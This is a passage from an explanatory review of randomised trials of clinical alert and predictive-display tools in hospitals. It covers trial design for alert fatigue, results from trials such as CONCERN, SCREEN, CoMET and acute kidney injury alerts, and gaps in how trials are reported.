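Here p is the share of decisions made with the tool, m is the share of its recommendations that are correct, and b is the strength of the fatigue. If p is 50%, m is 75% and b is 0.2, the overestimate is 1.25 percentage points. Wrong advice eventually lowers agreement by five points if the tool is always on, but by only 2.5 points if it is on half the time. Each point of agreement raises accuracy by half a point, because following the tool is right 75% of the time and going against it is right 25% of the time.

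The model assumes that people quickly learn whether the advice was wrong, which often isn't true on a ward. It also assumes that fatigue makes people disagree with the tool both when it gives an alert and when it doesn't. A tired nurse might instead ignore alerts but still trust the tool when there is no alert. The exact size of the error is therefore uncertain, but such a trial could plausibly make an alert look better than it is. If people instead become more willing to follow a fairly accurate tool, the same design underestimates the benefit.

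Other trials randomise each decision-maker to have the tool always or never. This gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect at any point in the trial, as long as the two groups don't influence each other. However, everyone in the group with the tool is equally experienced with it, so after the first decision there are no new users to compare them with.

Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design separates three effects of a tool by varying when people have it. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing new users with people who haven't yet had the tool gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new ones gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. The Polish colonoscopy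 study lacked that last comparison.

| Unit randomised | Global effect | Immediate effect | Habituation and skilling effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Biased if behaviour adapts | Only at the first decision | No |
| Each decision-maker, always or never | Yes | Only at the first decision | No |
| Each decision-maker, stepped double wedge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This design makes the estimates less precise. In a trial with 100 clinicians and five time periods, under Wang and Baiocchi's formulas, about 15 people would never have the tool, 12 would always have it, 42 would start later and 30 would lose it. In the last period, only the first two groups, 27 people in total, contribute to the estimate of the global effect. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, the confidence interval for that effect would be about 1.9 times as wide as in a trial where 50 people always had the tool and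 50 never did. The hospital would need about 3.7 times as many clinicians to make up for this. The estimates of the immediate and skilling effects are also imprecise, because each relies on a group of roughly 7 to 12 people who have just started or stopped using the tool.

The design also needs many decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision does. In simulations with an alert-fatigue strength of 0.2, its total error (bias and random variation combined) was smaller only with about 5,800 or more decision-makers. The median trial in the review had 89. A hospital that wants to know only whether to install an alert would do better to randomise people to always or never see it.

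A less demanding compromise would be to run that simpler trial and, in the last period, give the tool to some of the people who had never had it and take it away from some who always had. Researchers could then estimate all four effects at one point in time without losing precision in earlier periods, but they couldn't measure how quickly people became habituated.

All of these designs are harder to run on a ward, where one nurse can tell another about an alert. Patients may also compete for the same intensive care beds, so an alert that gets one patient a bed can delay another's transfer. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole wards or hospitals instead. This reduces the influence of one group on another, but the number of wards or hospitals then limits the trial's precision, however many patients take part.

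### Trials that measured patient outcomes

The CONCERN early warning system predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, because a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and at unusual times. It shows each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and users can open it to see the reasons for the prediction.

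Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States to show the icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. In units with the icon, the adjusted risk of death at any given time was 36% lower (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely. The team also reported shorter stays (ratio 0.91), but Yin and colleagues give a corrected ratio of 0.96.

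The reduction in deaths is impressive, but some of it may come from how the team counted them. The analysis followed each patient only until the first of several events, including sepsis, cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care and death. It recorded 181 deaths as a first event with the icon and 265 without it. A patient who moved to intensive care and then died would count as a transfer, not a death. The icon increased transfers, so more deaths may have gone uncounted when it was in use. The published counts don't show how large this effect was.

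The trial also excluded patients who had do-not-resuscitate orders before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders with the sickest patients, more of those patients would have been excluded in the units with the icon. The trial remains the most encouraging evidence for a passive display, but a count of all deaths in each group would be more convincing than the hazard ratio.

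A Saudi trial called SCREEN tested a simpler system, a rule-based alert for sepsis. The researchers randomised 45 wards in five hospitals to switch it on at different times. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert ran invisibly on each ward until then, and these periods served as the comparison. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among the 60,055 patients analysed, fewer died in hospital within 90 days with the alert. Patients with an alert were also more likely to receive intravenous fluids and a blood test for lactate, which can reveal severe sepsis. Some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial, which makes it harder to compare earlier and later months.

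Other trials found no benefit. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one US hospital. When an early warning score crossed a threshold, the system alerted the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but these outcomes were no less common among patients whose alerts reached the nurse manager than among similar patients whose alerts nobody received.

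Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, compared beds with and without CoMET, a display that uses continuous heart and breathing data to show how a patient's risk changes over time. The display, together with training for staff, did not improve patient outcomes. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and the analysis excluded those patients from that point on. Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because clinicians preferred to put sicker patients in the display beds. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the display doesn't work, and clinicians evidently thought it useful enough to move patients for it.

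Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, may have done harm. They typically sound when a blood test shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. Wilson and colleagues tested an alert in six US hospitals in a trial published in 2021. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that the results differed substantially between hospitals, and *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients in the non-teaching hospitals had a higher death rate with the alert than with usual care. An earlier trial by Wilson and colleagues found more dialysis among surgical patients whose doctors received alerts.

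Both warnings come from subgroup analyses, which often produce false findings. Even if an alert had no effect in any of ten independent subgroups, the chance of a statistically significant result in at least one would be 40%. But harm is plausible, because an alert can prompt unnecessary treatment or lead doctors to stop a drug that the patient needs. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a review of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, found that kidney alerts were not associated with fewer deaths. The alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, but also with more dialysis.

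Kidney alerts also show why randomisation matters. Of ten non-randomised studies summarised in *Automated Electronic Alert*, seven reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. Non-randomised comparisons can mislead. In the Korean study of cardiac arrest alerts, Park and colleagues compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they didn't. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient could end up in the second group because their heart stopped before anyone responded, which would make responding look more effective than it was. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial at several hospitals that avoids this problem by randomising when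 groups of wards start using a cardiac arrest alert.

### Whether the display, workflow or model made the difference

The trials differed in what the tool measured, who saw its output and what happened next.

| Trial | Basis of the warning | Who received it, and how | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Nurses' record-keeping | Whole team, as a coloured icon | Fewer |
| SCREEN | Simple sepsis rule | Treating team, as an alert | Fewer |
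| Bailey and colleagues | Early warning score | Nurse manager, as an alert | No clear difference |
| CoMET | Continuous heart and breathing data | Staff, as a display of changing risk | No improvement in outcomes |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | Rise in creatinine | Clinicians, as an alert | More in non-teaching hospitals |

A more sophisticated model doesn't seem to be necessary for a benefit, since SCREEN used a simple rule. The choice between passive and active displays can't explain the results by itself, because CONCERN and CoMET both used passive ones. The trial by Bailey and colleagues gives the best hint that workflow matters. Its alerts identified the right patients, so the problem was probably what happened after the nurse manager received them, or a lack of effective treatment.

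The CONCERN team attributes its results partly to sharing information. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. In her slides *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, Rossetti (2026) also credits it with timely transfers to intensive care. This explanation fits the increase in transfers, but the trial had no group in which only the nurses saw the icon, so it can't show that sharing the information contributed to the results. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

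Combining the trials doesn't show whether predictive alerts work either. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 trials and estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22 for alerts and displays based on predictive models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This range includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The estimate relies on only two trials, one of them CoMET. It leaves out CONCERN, which included intensive care units and reported its results in a different form, and *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients that met its primary outcome.

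No trial in the review directly compared the main types of surveillance. A hospital group could use the same model on every ward and randomise wards to a passive icon or an interruptive alert, each with or without a required bedside check. This would separate the effects of the display and the bedside check from those of the model.

Trials could also report how often the tool changes a decision. Wang and Baiocchi show that, under certain assumptions,

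effect among changed decisions = overall effect ÷ share of decisions changed.

Suppose an alert persuades staff to treat an extra 4% of patients early and reduces deaths by 0.2 percentage points overall. Among the patients whose treatment changed, deaths would have fallen by five points (0.2 / 0.04). The alert would be helping a lot when staff follow it, so the hospital should look for ways to get them to follow it more often. If the alert changed treatment for 40% of patients with the same overall gain, the fall would be only half a point, and the hospital should examine the treatment itself. This calculation assumes that the alert affects patients only through the decision to treat early, and that it never leads anyone to do the opposite of what it recommends.

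### What trial reports leave out

Many trial reports lack the information a hospital needs to judge whether the results apply there. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into patient records, 96 of which tested alerts. Their search ended in April 2022, so the review doesn't cover the recent AI trials.

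Only six of the 106 reports mentioned whether the hospital already used other decision-support tools. This is a serious gap, because an alert that works well as the only one on a ward may work badly as the thirtieth of the day. A new alert can also distract staff from existing ones. Suppose it leads to three extra useful actions a day, but the share of the other tools' 100 useful daily alerts that staff act on falls from 60% to 55%. The ward would have a net loss of two useful actions a day, but a trial that measured only responses to the new alert would show a benefit.

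Only 14 trials measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and three described continuing checks on the tool's performance. Seven broke down their results by type of user, so most reports can't show, for example, whether an alert helped nurses but not doctors. In 47 trials, staff also received other support, such as education or regular feedback. If the comparison group didn't receive the same support, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the alert.

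The main outcomes are often weak too. Of the 106 trials, 65 reported a positive result for their main outcome. Only 46 of the 106 included a clinical measure in that outcome, and the other 60 measured only processes, such as whether a doctor ordered a recommended test. A process measure is useful when good evidence already shows that the process helps patients, but much less useful for a new prediction, because perhaps nobody knows yet how staff should respond to it.

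Reporting guidelines address some of these gaps. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for trials of AI in health care, state what the tool is for, who should use it and where it fits into patients' care. Rossetti and colleagues go through the checklist for the CONCERN trial in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025). Few trials are reported this thoroughly. They cite a 2022 review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care, none of which met every CONSORT-AI standard.

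A report may leave out the other alerts on the ward even if it describes a tool's purpose, users and setting. A hospital considering a new display should therefore ask the vendor or researchers how many other alerts staff received during the trial, how often they responded to them, and whether that changed after the new display was introduced.
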